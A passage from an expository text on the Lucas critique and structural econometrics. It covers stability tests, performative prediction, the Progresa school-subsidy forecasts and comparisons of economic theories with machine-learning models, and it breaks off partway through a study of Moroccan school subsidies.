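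Building expectations into a model to avoid the problem can make matters worse, as Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*. They fitted two kinds of small model to American data from 1966 to 1997. In the backward-looking kind, inflation and output depended only on past values. The forward-looking kind came from theories of people who plan ahead, and made inflation and output depend on expected future values. Estrella and Fuhrer then tested whether the coefficients had changed at known turning points in monetary policy, above all October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it operated. They found clear changes in the forward-looking models but no significant change in the backward-looking one.

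Poor fit explains part of this. Before the 1979 break, the simplest forward-looking model's predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation, compared with 0.80 for the backward-looking model. This forward-looking model's instability came entirely from its constant terms. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they also found a significant but much weaker change in the backward-looking model, in 1983. The study therefore shows that calling a parameter structural doesn't make it stable, and that a wrong theory of behaviour can be less reliable than a reduced form, but it doesn't show that people ignore policy.

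Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offers an explanation for the stability of backward-looking models. He simulated economies in which people look ahead, so that the critique is true by construction. Each simulation covered 30 years under one interest-rate rule and 30 under another, and the rules differed by about as much as estimates of the Federal Reserve's behaviour before and after 1980. He then fitted a backward-looking model and tested whether its coefficients had changed. When nothing has changed, the test still reports a change 5 percent of the time. Across the forward-looking economies, the median detection rate was 6 percent and the highest was 15.8 percent.

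A weak test could produce the same result, but the average coefficients hardly differed between rules. In the rebate example, a fall in the carry-over from 0.9 to 0.85 would lower the true slope only from 1.8 to 1.7, so the old model's slope would be 6 percent too high. A fall to 0.2 would make it 350 percent too high. Rudebusch warns that a model that survived past policy changes may not suit rules outside historical experience. His result also depends on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When he roughly doubled that response, the test detected a change in up to 45 percent of samples.

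### The defenders' reply

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, argue that the earlier tests missed real changes. They first cite Jesper Lindé's 2001 finding that tests for super exogeneity are unreliable in samples of the usual size. Their own objection concerns the 1970s, when by many estimates the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than one point for each point of inflation. In standard models, a response this weak allows many paths for inflation, depending on what people believe. Rudebusch had raised the estimated response above one to keep his simulations stable, whereas Lubik and Surico kept it low for the first period and raised it for the second.

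This change of policy cut the typical size of the unexplained errors in the backward-looking equations by more than half. The standard test for a break assumes that the errors are equally variable in both periods, and it works poorly when they aren't. In the simulations, the standard test detected the change in the inflation equation 9 percent of the time, and a corrected test 45 percent. For the output equation, the figures were 3 and 17 percent. In American data from 1960 to 2005, the standard test found no break in either equation, while the corrected test found one in both, with estimated dates of 1981 for inflation and 1983 for output.

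This weakens the evidence against the critique more than it establishes the critique. Even the corrected test missed most of the simulated changes, so failing to find a break in real data is weak evidence that none occurred. But a break soon after Volcker's reforms could have causes other than changed expectations. The result also depends on a particular view of the 1970s. When Lubik and Surico simulated a change between two strong responses to inflation, the corrected test detected it in the inflation equation only 23 percent of the time.

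Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, attributes most large forecasting failures to a different cause, a sudden shift in the average level of a variable, such as an economy's average growth rate. A model that still uses the old average will err in the same direction every time. Changes in how variables respond to one another are much harder to detect. In the rebate example, x averages zero, so a model that keeps the slope of 1.8 overpredicts spending when x is positive and underpredicts it when x is negative, and these errors cancel out on average. Hendry simulated a system of two variables in which three of the four response coefficients changed sign halfway through 120 observations. Standard tests detected the change less than 25 percent of the time.

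Hendry concludes that the critique is probably irrelevant to forecasting failures. The same simulation is worrying for policy, because a model fitted across the break gave misleading estimates of how the system responds to a shock, and the tests usually did not detect the break. If changes in responses are this hard to detect, it is also less reassuring that Ericsson and Irons found no evidence for the critique.

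Hendry also argues that in a world of sudden shifts, sensible people would use simple forecasting rules that cope well with them, and that these rules need not change when policy does. Suppose everyone expects next year's rebate to equal this year's. Spending is then 2x, whatever the carry-over, and the fitted slope stays the same under the new policy rule. People could plausibly forecast this way under the old policy rule, where the average squared error is only 5 percent larger than the best possible. With a carry-over of 0.2, it is 67 percent larger, and people have more reason to change their method. The critique therefore matters most when a policy change is large enough to make people's old forecasting method much less accurate than the best one.

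Lucas's critique may have influenced economics more than this evidence justified. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas and his allies turned valid points into false general claims, and that this held back practical work on monetary policy until the 1990s. Lucas's paper also supports a milder reading. It describes forecasting with θ(λ) as scientifically more demanding but "entirely operational", as long as the policy is a rule people understand.

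### When the prediction is the policy

A related problem arises when people react to a model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, named this problem and analyzed it in general terms. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, but in their framework the distribution depends on which model is in use, much as θ depends on λ in Lucas's formula. The people whose outcomes change need not know about the model. In the hypothetical hospital that withdrew radiotherapy from patients with poor predicted survival, the predictions changed outcomes through the doctors' decisions.

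Suppose that a navigation app forecasts the delay on a bridge. Without a forecast the delay is 60 minutes, and each minute of forecast delay persuades enough drivers to go elsewhere to cut the actual delay by half a minute:

actual delay = 60 − 0.5 · forecast

A model trained on the old data forecasts a delay of 60 minutes, and the delay falls to 30. After retraining on that delay, the model forecasts 30, and the delay rises to 45. Further retraining brings the delay to 37.5, then 41.25, and eventually 40, where the forecast is correct. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles like this if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. If drivers responded more than one for one, each forecast would miss by more than the last.

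Retraining finds a forecast that is accurate once people have reacted to it, but that forecast may not produce the best results. A forecast of 50 minutes would be wrong, yet it would cut the delay to 35 minutes. To choose forecasts by their effects, the app's operator has to know the 0.5. The operator could estimate it by randomly varying the published forecasts, but the estimate would hold only while drivers believed the forecasts.

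## How does a structural economic model forecast an untried policy?

Economists who accepted Lucas's critique began to model the decisions behind a pattern in behaviour instead of the pattern itself, an approach called structural estimation. They write down what people can choose, what each choice brings them and what they believe about the future. They estimate unknown quantities, such as preferences, from past behaviour. To forecast a new policy's effects, they alter the part of the model that the policy would change and work out what the same people would choose.

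In a hypothetical example, parents decide whether their child goes to school, which is free, or works for a wage w. The parents earn y and value the child's schooling at v pesos, where v varies between families.

1. **Specify the choice.** School is worth y + v to the parents and work is worth y + w, so they choose school if v is greater than w.
2. **Estimate the preferences.** Attendance is 60 percent in villages where children earn 20 pesos, 40 percent where they earn 30, and 20 percent where they earn 40. If families value schooling alike in all the villages, these figures fit values of v spread evenly from 0 to 50.
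3. **Change the policy.** The government offers 10 pesos for attendance, which makes school worth y + v + 10.
4. **Solve again.** Where the wage is 30, parents now choose school if v is greater than 20.
5. **Read off behaviour and welfare.** Attendance rises from 40 to 60 percent. Families who would have chosen school anyway gain 10 pesos each, and those who switch gain 5 on average. The average gain over all families is 5 pesos, and the subsidy costs the government 6. It is therefore worth paying only if schooling has benefits that the parents leave out of v.

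A flexible model trained on the same villages would learn that attendance is 100 − 2w percent, which fits the records equally well. But it has no input for a subsidy, because nobody in the records received one. To forecast a subsidy's effect from this curve, the analyst has to know that the 2 measures how parents respond to the money they give up by choosing school, and that a subsidy reduces this amount. The modeller likewise needs parameters with a meaning, to know that the policy changes what school pays but not v. Nobody could sort the weights of a neural network into those the policy changes and those it doesn't. Because v is in pesos, the modeller can also use it to calculate the welfare figures, which attendance records alone do not contain.

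The people in such a model need not be rational. They can have habits and mistaken beliefs, provided the modeller can say how the policy would affect these. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, the economist John Rust (2014) quotes Jacob Marschak's definition of a structure as a set of relations describing behaviour, institutions and technology, together with the joint distribution of the unobserved disturbances. This is close to the definition of a structural causal model.

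### A subsidy for something that was already free

The invented example assumes that an extra peso is worth the same to rich and poor parents, and that v has a particular distribution. *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs* (Todd and Wolpin, 2006) shows that a forecast may need neither assumption. Todd and Wolpin let parents care about consumption and schooling in any way, and compare what different families can afford.

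| Family | Consumption if the child attends school | Consumption if the child works |
|---|---|---|
| Income 100, child wage 30, no subsidy | 100 | 130 |
| Income 100, child wage 30, subsidy of 10 | 110 | 130 |
| Income 110, child wage 20, no subsidy | 110 | 130 |

The last two families face the same choice, so they will make the same decision if they have the same preferences. In general, a family with income y and child wage w that is offered a subsidy s can consume y + s with the child at school or y + w with the child at work. An unsubsidised family with income y + s and child wage w − s has the same two options.

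To forecast the subsidy's effect on the first family, the analyst therefore takes the attendance rate among unsubsidised families with 110 and 20 and subtracts the rate among those with 100 and 30. Repeating this for every family and averaging the results gives the programme's effect. The analyst can also use the attendance rate at 110 and 20 to work out how many families would collect the subsidy, and so what it would cost.

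Any flexible model can estimate how attendance varies with income and the child's wage. The economic theory only determines the income and wage at which to evaluate that relationship. Forecasting the untried policy therefore still requires a structural assumption, but the assumption doesn't restrict the shape of the fitted relationship. This illustrates what Heckman calls Marschak's maxim, the principle that the analyst needs to know only as much of the structure as the question requires.

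Todd and Wolpin applied the method to Progresa, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school. The government had randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the programme or to wait. Todd and Wolpin used data only on children aged 12 to 15 in the villages that waited, where nobody had received a payment. They took the lowest wage for day labourers in each village as the child's potential wage. For boys and girls as a whole, the forecasts came within 2.5 percentage points of the effects measured in the experiment.

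The method relies on several assumptions, and a policy or a data set can violate any of them:

- **The subsidy works only through the family budget.** If parents take the payment as a sign that schooling matters, subsidised families will choose school more often than the families matched to them.
- **The matched families have the same preferences.** Villages with low child wages may be remote places where parents think differently about school. The comparison is then confounded, as in any other observational study.
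- **Such families exist in the data.** For about a tenth of the children, Todd and Wolpin found too few families with the required income and wage. When they considered a subsidy half as large again, this was true of about three in five boys and two in five girls.
- **The child either attends school or works.** Suppose the child can also stay at home. The subsidised family then consumes 100 if the child stays at home, but its match consumes 110. No combination of income and wage reproduces all three options.
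- **The analyst knows the wage each child could earn.** If the records show wages only for children who work, the analyst has to model the missing ones. Todd and Wolpin do this by assuming that wages follow a lognormal distribution.

Changes to a family's income and the child's wage in each year may also be unable to reproduce a payment that grows with each completed year of school. For example, they cannot reproduce a bonus that a family gets only if the child attends for two years in a row. Progresa's payments rose with the school grade, from 70 pesos a month in the third grade to 255 for girls in the ninth. Todd and Wolpin's forecast avoids this problem by treating each year's decision separately, so it does not account for any parents who kept a child in school to qualify for larger payments later.

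When no match exists, the modeller has to return to an explicit utility function and solve for the choices under the new policy.

### Decisions that depend on the future

Many decisions pay off only later. Suppose a bus engine costs nothing extra to run in its first year, $1,000 extra in its second, $2,000 extra in its third, and so on. Replacing it costs R thousand dollars, including costs that no invoice shows, such as the days when the bus is off the road. Ignoring interest, a company that replaces its engines every T years pays on average

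R/T + (T − 1)/2

thousand dollars a year per bus. If R is 8, replacement every four years is cheapest. If R rises to 18, the best interval is six years. A model trained only on past replacements would learn that engines last four years and would predict the same after the price rise.

An analyst who sees the company replace its engines every four years can also infer that R is between 6 and 10, because four years is the best interval only in that range. If the price of an engine then rises by $10,000, the new R is between 16 and 20. Six years is best throughout that range, so the analyst can forecast the response without knowing R exactly. If R doubles instead, the forecast depends on its original value, because the best interval is five years if R was 6 and six years if it was 10.

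John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for estimating decisions over time from data. The person in charge does not always replace an engine at the same mileage, so the model includes random factors ε that this person sees and the analyst does not. In the notation of Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, slightly simplified, the value of being in state x is

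V(x, ε) = max over a of { π(a, x) + ε(a) + β · E[V(x′, ε′) | a, x] }

Here x is the mileage, a is the action (keep or replace), π is the immediate payoff, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the future. The last term is the expected value of being in next period's state x′, which depends on today's action. Economists call this a Bellman equation.

To estimate the model, the analyst guesses the costs, solves the equation for V and calculates how probable the recorded decisions would be. The analyst then adjusts the guess until those decisions are as probable as possible. To forecast the effect of a new engine price, the analyst changes the replacement cost and solves for V again. Rust repeated this for a range of replacement costs to obtain a demand curve for engines.

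The analyst also has to specify what the decision-maker believes, usually by assuming rational expectations, meaning that beliefs about future mileage match the frequencies in the records. Rust, in his 2010 comments on Michael Keane's *Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics*, calls this assumption hardly innocuous or even plausible. The assumption directly affects the forecast. If the company expects engine prices to fall back next year, it will postpone replacement for longer than the model predicts.

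### Which forecasts survive when the model is not identified?

Recorded choices do not determine the payoffs, even when the beliefs, the discount weight β and the distribution of the random factors are given. With A actions and X states, there are A · X payoffs to find, but the data contain only (A − 1) · X independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. The modeller has to supply the other X restrictions, often by setting some cost to zero.

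Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how this can affect a forecast, using a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. In the true model, the firm pays an entry cost of 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 for each further period it stays, and receives a scrap value of 10 when it leaves. An analyst who cannot observe these values might set either the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero and estimate the rest. The table shows the results for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

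| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Chance of entry, subsidy of 10% of the entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Change in the firm's value from the 10% subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

All three models fit the firm's past behaviour perfectly, and they give the same forecast for a subsidy of a fixed amount because the analyst knows the 0.9 without knowing the entry cost. The size of a 10 percent subsidy depends on the entry cost, which the analyst cannot learn from the data. Setting the scrap value to zero makes the estimated entry cost negative, so the "subsidy" works as a tax and the forecast goes in the wrong direction.

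Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a general test for whether a forecast depends on the arbitrary restrictions. Forecasts of behaviour and welfare don't depend on them when a policy adds a known amount to a payoff. The same is true for forecasts of behaviour when a policy removes an option, unless it also changes how the remaining states evolve in certain ways. Forecasts usually do depend on the restrictions when a payoff changes by a percentage, or when one group is given another's preferences, for example to estimate how much of a wage gap is due to preferences. Forecasts for a change in how demand or prices fluctuate generally depend on the restrictions if the payoffs can take any form. They often don't in the models that economists use, but only if the models' functional forms are correct.

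The difference also matters with real data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated a model of American farmers who choose each year whether to plant crops. One version assumed, as an earlier study had, that a farmer who leaves a field out of crops pays no switching cost. The other used land prices instead, and its estimates contradicted the assumption. Both versions gave the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57. For a policy resembling a fertilizer tax, the first version predicted a 32 percent increase in cropland and the second a 16 percent decrease.

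An economist can therefore have good reason to trust one forecast from a model but not another. For forecasts that fail the test, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, calculate the range of answers that the data and mild restrictions allow.

### Where theory runs out

In *Measurement without Theory* (1947), Tjalling Koopmans criticised a large statistical study of business cycles for refusing to use any theory of economic behaviour, which he thought limited the study's value to policymakers. Kenneth Wolpin extended the argument in *The Limits of Inference without Theory* (2013), using examples such as a comparison of seven education subsidies that would have been far too expensive to test by experiment. Rust agrees with both but thinks Wolpin overlooked the limits of inference *with* theory, and describes four of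 them.

The most basic problem is that perhaps no parameter is policy invariant. Robert Moffitt found in 1983 that only 69 percent of eligible American families took part in the main welfare programme, and attributed the gap to the stigma of applying. Economists often treat this stigma as part of a person's preferences. But a government can increase it by portraying claimants as cheats, and Rust suggests that American governments did so while tightening the rules. In the school example, suppose parents come to see attendance as something done for money, and v falls by 5 pesos in every family. The subsidy then raises attendance to 50 percent instead of 60.

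Wolpin conceded to Rust that some of his forecasts, such as the effect of a time limit on welfare, are not credible if the new policy changes the stigma of receiving welfare. Heckman replied that economists can model how preferences develop. They would still have to assume that something in that model stays fixed. Rust warns that structural econometrics could one day face its own version of Lucas's critique.

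Computation also limits these models. If each variable in a dynamic model can take ten values, three variables give 1,000 states and ten give 10 billion, and the modeller has to find the best action in every one. Modellers therefore leave out much that matters. Approximate methods help in some cases. Rust doubts that people solve such problems themselves, and thinks they may use rules of thumb that are much easier to compute. But many rules could explain the same data.

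This leads to the problem of rival theories, which Rust considers the most fundamental. With enough freedom to choose preferences, an economist can explain almost any behaviour as the best possible choice. People who plan decades ahead can make the same decisions as people who ignore the future entirely. Economists choose between such theories by assuming particular functional forms. Heckman and Salvador Navarro complained that Rust's results on this point had made the whole approach's evidence seem to depend on the investigator's whim.

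Rust replies that every model is an approximation, so a model should be judged by whether it fits and forecasts better than its competitors. An experiment can eliminate theories that predict its outcome wrongly. However, Rust accepts that many theories may make the same predictions for both the old policy and the tested one, but different predictions for the next policy. The firm in the table above is an example of how large those differences can be.

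Some models also allow several outcomes even when every parameter is known. For example, students may find it worth working hard only if enough of their classmates do. Everyone working and nobody working may then both be equilibria, meaning that no student would gain by acting differently. In a model of this kind by Todd and Wolpin, a class of N students has up to 2ᴺ equilibria, or over a million for 20 students. An extra assumption about the students' costs reduces that maximum to 21. If a new policy leaves several equilibria possible, the theory does not determine which one will follow. The modeller can assume that the class stays near its present equilibrium, but this is another assumption that does not come from the data.

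Christopher Sims had made a related objection in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), calling the restrictions in the large forecasting models "incredible". To identify their equations, modellers assumed that many variables had no direct effect on many others, often without a theory that implied this. Sims proposed predicting every variable from the recent values of all of them. His method, vector autoregression, drops most of the doubtful restrictions and often forecasts well. But to find the effect of a change in interest rates, analysts have to put some restrictions back, for instance that output does not respond to interest rates within the same month. They need fewer restrictions than the large models did, but Lucas's objection still applies to forecasts for a new policy rule.

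### Theory or research design?

Many economists responded to such doubts by looking for better comparisons instead of better models. In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) credit the improvement in empirical work to research designs that use real experiments or natural ones, in which an accident of history or administration assigns a policy almost at random. They urge economists who study industries and whole economies, where such designs are still rare, to use them too.

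One of their main pieces of evidence is a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde. LaLonde used the statistical models of the time to re-estimate the effect of a job-training programme that researchers had already evaluated with a randomised trial. The results often differed considerably from the trial's, and the usual tests gave little help in choosing the right model. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that analysts should have checked the models against earnings from before the programme. They found that the models that passed this check gave results close to the trial's.

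Keane replies to the advocates of research design that all empirical work in economics depends on prior theoretical assumptions, whether stated or not. Rust, commenting on Keane, notes that many studies of treatment effects assume no unmeasured confounding, which he finds harder to believe than many of the functional forms that structural modellers use. This is a fair point about observational studies, but it has much less force against a randomised trial, where the researcher makes the assumption true by design. Researchers have no comparable way to keep people's preferences fixed when a policy changes.

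Heckman objects that when researchers define causal effects as the results of experiments, their method determines which questions they ask. The Progresa trial measured the effect of one schedule of payments. It could not by itself show what a different schedule would do, or how much either was worth to the families. Nevo and Whinston (2010), in *Taking the Dogma out of Econometrics*, likewise argue that structural methods have contributed to the credibility revolution and have important advantages for some questions. Heckman has also criticised structural econometrics, writing that its early programme had not been "empirically fruitful".

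Neither side could point to many practical successes. Rust could name only a few cases where a structural model had measurably improved a real decision. The clearest was a new pay plan for contact-lens salespeople. Rust asked Heckman and the econometrician Charles Manski for their best examples of econometrics improving policy. Heckman didn't reply, and Manski could not easily think of any work in empirical social science that met the standard.

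Experiments and structural models are most useful together. An experiment gives a credible estimate of one policy's effect, and a model that predicts this effect using only data from the control group has passed a test that few wrong models would pass. The modeller can then forecast the effects of similar policies with more confidence. But the test checks only the assumptions used to predict the effect of the policy that was tried. If a model correctly predicts the effect of paying families for school attendance, that is little evidence that it can predict the effect of making school compulsory.

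### What machine learning can take over

In *Machine learning and structural econometrics*, Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2020) expect machine learning to extend the range of questions structural models can answer. They also recommend dropping the assumption that people are perfectly rational, as machine learning does. But they think machine learning is unlikely, for the foreseeable future, to replace human creativity and knowledge in building models, especially for forecasting untried policies.

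Machine learning has since taken over more of the work that comes after the modeller has specified the choice. *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (Wei and Jiang, 2020, revised 2024) replaces the repeated search for the best-fitting parameters with a neural network. Wei and Jiang use the economic model to simulate a data set for each of many possible parameter values, then train the network to recover those values from summary statistics of the simulated data. The trained network estimates the parameters from the same statistics of the real data, and can also report how uncertain its estimates are. These estimates still depend on the economic model's assumptions, because every training example was simulated under them. If the real data came from a process that violated those assumptions, the network would still return parameters for the same model.

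Farrell and colleagues, who built a demand curve into their network for the loans, describe economic structure and machine learning as complements.

The prediction about human creativity has held up less well than the rest. Language models can now propose an economic model, derive its implications and write the program that estimates it, so the modeller need not be a person. But records from a single policy regime still cannot show whether parents treat a subsidy like a lower child wage, or whether v will stay the same once the payments begin. Whether an economist or a language model makes these assumptions, they need support from elsewhere, such as evidence from other programmes.

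## Do structured models predict new settings better than flexible ones?

Researchers have rarely tested structural models against flexible ones in settings that neither had been fitted to. In the largest such test, on how people value gambles, economic theories predicted slightly worse than flexible methods for the groups of people used to fit the models, but the theories' worst errors on other groups were much smaller. Most tests on real policies only compare a structural model's forecast with the actual outcome or with a cruder method's forecast, and the results are mixed.

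### Gambles in forty-four subject pools

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, from 14 papers in experimental economics. For each gamble they were shown, participants stated their certainty equivalent, the sure payment they considered exactly as good as the gamble. Each gamble pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, so a model has only three inputs.

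One of the economic models, expected utility, has a single parameter for how strongly people dislike risk. Another, cumulative prospect theory, also lets people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. For gains, it predicts the certainty equivalent y from

y^α = w(p) · z₁^α + (1 − w(p)) · z₂^α

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A fourth parameter, β, replaces α for losses. The flexible competitors were a random forest and a kernel regression.

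Within a single pool, the flexible methods had a small advantage. In 38 of the 44 pools, both predicted held-out answers better than either theory. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the forest's, and expected utility's error was 1.21 times the forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one pool and used it, unchanged, to predict the answers in another. Some pools are harder to predict than others, because their members disagree more about the same gamble. To allow for this, the study divides the error of the transferred model by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new pool itself:

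normalised transfer error = error of the transferred model / lowest error of a model fitted to the new pool

A value of 1 means that the model fitted elsewhere predicts the new pool as accurately as the best model fitted to that pool. If the transferred model is typically off by $26.20 and the best model by $10, the value is 2.62.

Across all pairs of pools, the middle 90 percent of values ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the forest. Andrews and colleagues prove that if the pools are like random draws from one population, such a range has at least an 81 percent chance of covering the error for a new pair. This figure is below 90 percent because there are only 44 pools. Both ranges start at the same value, so the choice of model hardly matters when a transfer is easy, but when a transfer is hard, the forest's errors can be more than twice as large.

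The forest did badly when the gambles changed, whereas a change of people hurt the theories and the flexible methods about equally. One of the 14 papers had put the same 27 gambles to people in 29 countries, and 23 of those gambles to people in a 30th. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test on these 30 groups alone, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable between methods, and the normalised errors differed only slightly.

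Suppose a model is trained only on a gamble that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances, which people value at $3. The model is then used to predict the value of a gamble that pays $20 with a one-in-ten chance and $10 otherwise. An expected-utility model fitted to the first gamble predicts just under $11. A decision tree fitted to the same gamble predicts $3, although the new gamble never pays less than $10.

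The data show the same pattern. In three of the pools, the probabilities varied but the prizes did not. When the models were trained on one of these pools, the forest's error was on average 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other training pools.

This is the problem of missing support again, and random forests and kernel regressions extrapolate especially poorly, as in the hotel example. Andrews and colleagues did not test a neural network. They found that the theories' advantage shrank when they trained the models on three pools instead of one. The result therefore supports the limited claim that theory helps most when the training data are too uniform to show how behaviour responds to the inputs that will change.

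With enough variety in its training data, a flexible model may not need the theory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, which they called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in nearly all the experiments. That resembles the test within a single pool, since the new participants faced familiar tasks. But Centaur also predicted behaviour well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, which is closer to a change of gambles.

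### What a theory's restrictions buy

A theory can fit well because it is right or because it can fit almost anything. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes two measures, developed by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, that help to separate these explanations. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

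completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

For gambles, the baseline might predict that everyone values a gamble at its average payout. If the baseline has an error of 10, the theory 6 and the best possible prediction 5, the theory is 80 percent complete. Even the best possible prediction has some error because people give different answers to the same question. Researchers can estimate this error from the average answer to each question, if they have many answers to each, or from the error of a flexible model. A flexible model is useful even to researchers who prefer theory, because it shows whether a better theory could improve predictions or they need to measure something else.

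Economic models are nearly complete for certainty equivalents of gambles with two or three known outcomes, and for average cooperation rates in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They are much less complete for gambles with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in unfamiliar games. In one repeated game, a leading model of learning was only about 30 percent complete. Liang considers it an open question what distinguishes the problems where theory does well.

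Restrictiveness measures how much a model rules out. The researcher generates many random patterns of behaviour, fits the model to each, and divides the model's average error by the baseline's. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than the baseline. Reinhard Selten's older measure is the share of possible patterns that a theory can fit exactly. On that measure, a theory that demand falls as price rises could score the same as an arbitrary checkerboard of permitted values. Restrictiveness gives the checkerboard a low score, because some permitted value is always close to the data.

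The version of prospect theory that is nearly complete for two-outcome gambles has a restrictiveness of only 0.28 on them, so its good fit is weak evidence that it describes how people think. The theory rules out more when each gamble has more possible prizes, so a good fit there would be stronger evidence.

The theory's formula partly explains how it can succeed across pools despite this low score. If both prizes are gains and both double, the predicted certainty equivalent also doubles, whatever the parameters, so a researcher who has seen only small prizes still gets a forecast for large ones. This property comes from writing the value of money as a power, z^α, a convenient form much like the logit curve for loans. People's choices fit it only approximately. Helga Fehr-Duda and colleagues reported in 2010 that people become relatively more averse to risk as the stakes grow, so the formula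 could mislead if the prizes were far larger.

A theory's record can also depend on the settings in which researchers have tested it. Level-1, a simple model of strategic games, assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks the best reply. It predicted behaviour in existing laboratory games very well. To test it more severely, Fudenberg and Liang trained a machine-learning algorithm to recognise games in which the model would fail, generated new games of this kind and recruited people to play them. Level-1 predicted these players' choices poorly, although the choices followed a consistent pattern that another model explained better.

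### The Mexican school subsidy

Forecasting the effects of a new policy is harder than forecasting answers to new gambles. Rust wrote in 2014 that it was still unclear whether structural models had made policy forecasts much more reliable, but he gave Todd and Wolpin "huge credit" for one success. They had built a dynamic model of Mexican parents' decisions about schooling and having children. They estimated it from families who had not yet received Progresa's payments, then used it to forecast 1998 school attendance in the villages where payments had begun.

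*Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods* (Chen, 2018) reports the forecast and actual percentages of children attending school in eight overlapping groups.

| Group | Villages without payments, 1998 | Forecast with payments | Actual with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 6–11 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Boys 6–11 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
| Girls 12–15 | 66.5 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
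| Boys 12–15 | 72.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| Girls 12–15, behind in school | 58.7 | 72.3 | 71.4 |
| Boys 12–15, behind in school | 67.4 | 72.9 | 71.6 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, primary school completed | 44.4 | 58.7 | 51.5 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, primary school completed | 57.1 | 66.7 | 58.3 |

The forecasts miss by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Assuming that the payments had no effect, and so predicting the rates in the first column, would have given an average miss of 5.1 points. The model therefore captured much of the programme's effect. It forecast much larger gains than occurred in the last two groups, but these contain only 66 girls and 96 boys, so their actual rates have standard errors of five or six points.

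This test compares a structural forecast with the actual outcome, but not with other models' forecasts. Chen added that comparison by training five machine-learning methods on the same families, though with slightly different rules for which records to keep. The methods were two kinds of decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and the lasso (a linear regression that drops weak predictors). Their average errors ranged from 2.15 to 2.54 points, all smaller than the structural model's. Chen concluded that the Lucas critique may not matter much in practice, at least for cash transfers.

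The comparison does not support that conclusion. None of the five models has an input for the subsidy, so it can change their forecasts only by adding to household income, as if parents received the money whether or not the child attended. The two decision trees make the same forecasts with or without the payments, yet both had smaller average errors than the structural model.

In the villages without payments in 1998, the simpler tree predicted that 73.7 percent of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend school, but only 67.3 percent did. For boys, it predicted 86.4 percent, compared with an actual 76.9 percent. The tree tended to overestimate attendance without the subsidy, and in the villages with payments this error partly offset the subsidy effect it had missed. A low average error in predicted attendance is therefore not evidence that a model can forecast a subsidy's effect. A fairer test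 would compare the predicted change in attendance with the change measured in the experiment.

Chen also had the models simulate each family's income, pregnancies and schooling from the year of marriage. For families in the control villages in 1997, the structural model's predicted attendance rates were off by 5.0 points on average and 7.9 at worst. The machine-learning models' average errors ranged from 5.3 to 12.8 points, and their worst single error was 38.7. Errors in predicted income and pregnancies had accumulated over the simulated years. The structural model was more accurate here, but the simulation involved no new policy.

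### From Mexico to Morocco

Governments need forecasts that lead to good decisions, so Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, judge methods by the decisions they recommend. They imagine an official in Morocco who has to choose which children should be eligible for a school subsidy before anyone there has received one. The official has the results of the Mexican experiment and records of Moroccan families without the subsidy. The researchers then use a later Moroccan experiment to evaluate each recommendation.

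The rule is to offer a child the payment if

(1 − g) · P(enrolled with payment) − P(enrolled without) ≥ 0

Here g is the cost of the payment as a share of the value of a year of school. For children aged ten or over, g is 0.15. If the payment raises their enrolment from 80 to 90 percent, the left side is 0.85 × 0.90 − 0.80 = −0.035, so the offer isn't worthwhile. Most of the money would go to families whose children would have enrolled anyway.

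Gechter and colleagues compared four methods:

- **Mexican effects by age and sex.** This method applied the average effect for each group in Mexico to the same group in Morocco. It recommended payments for 13 percent of children. Compared with paying for every child, this gave up 3.5 points of enrolment but came out 6.5 points ahead after costs.
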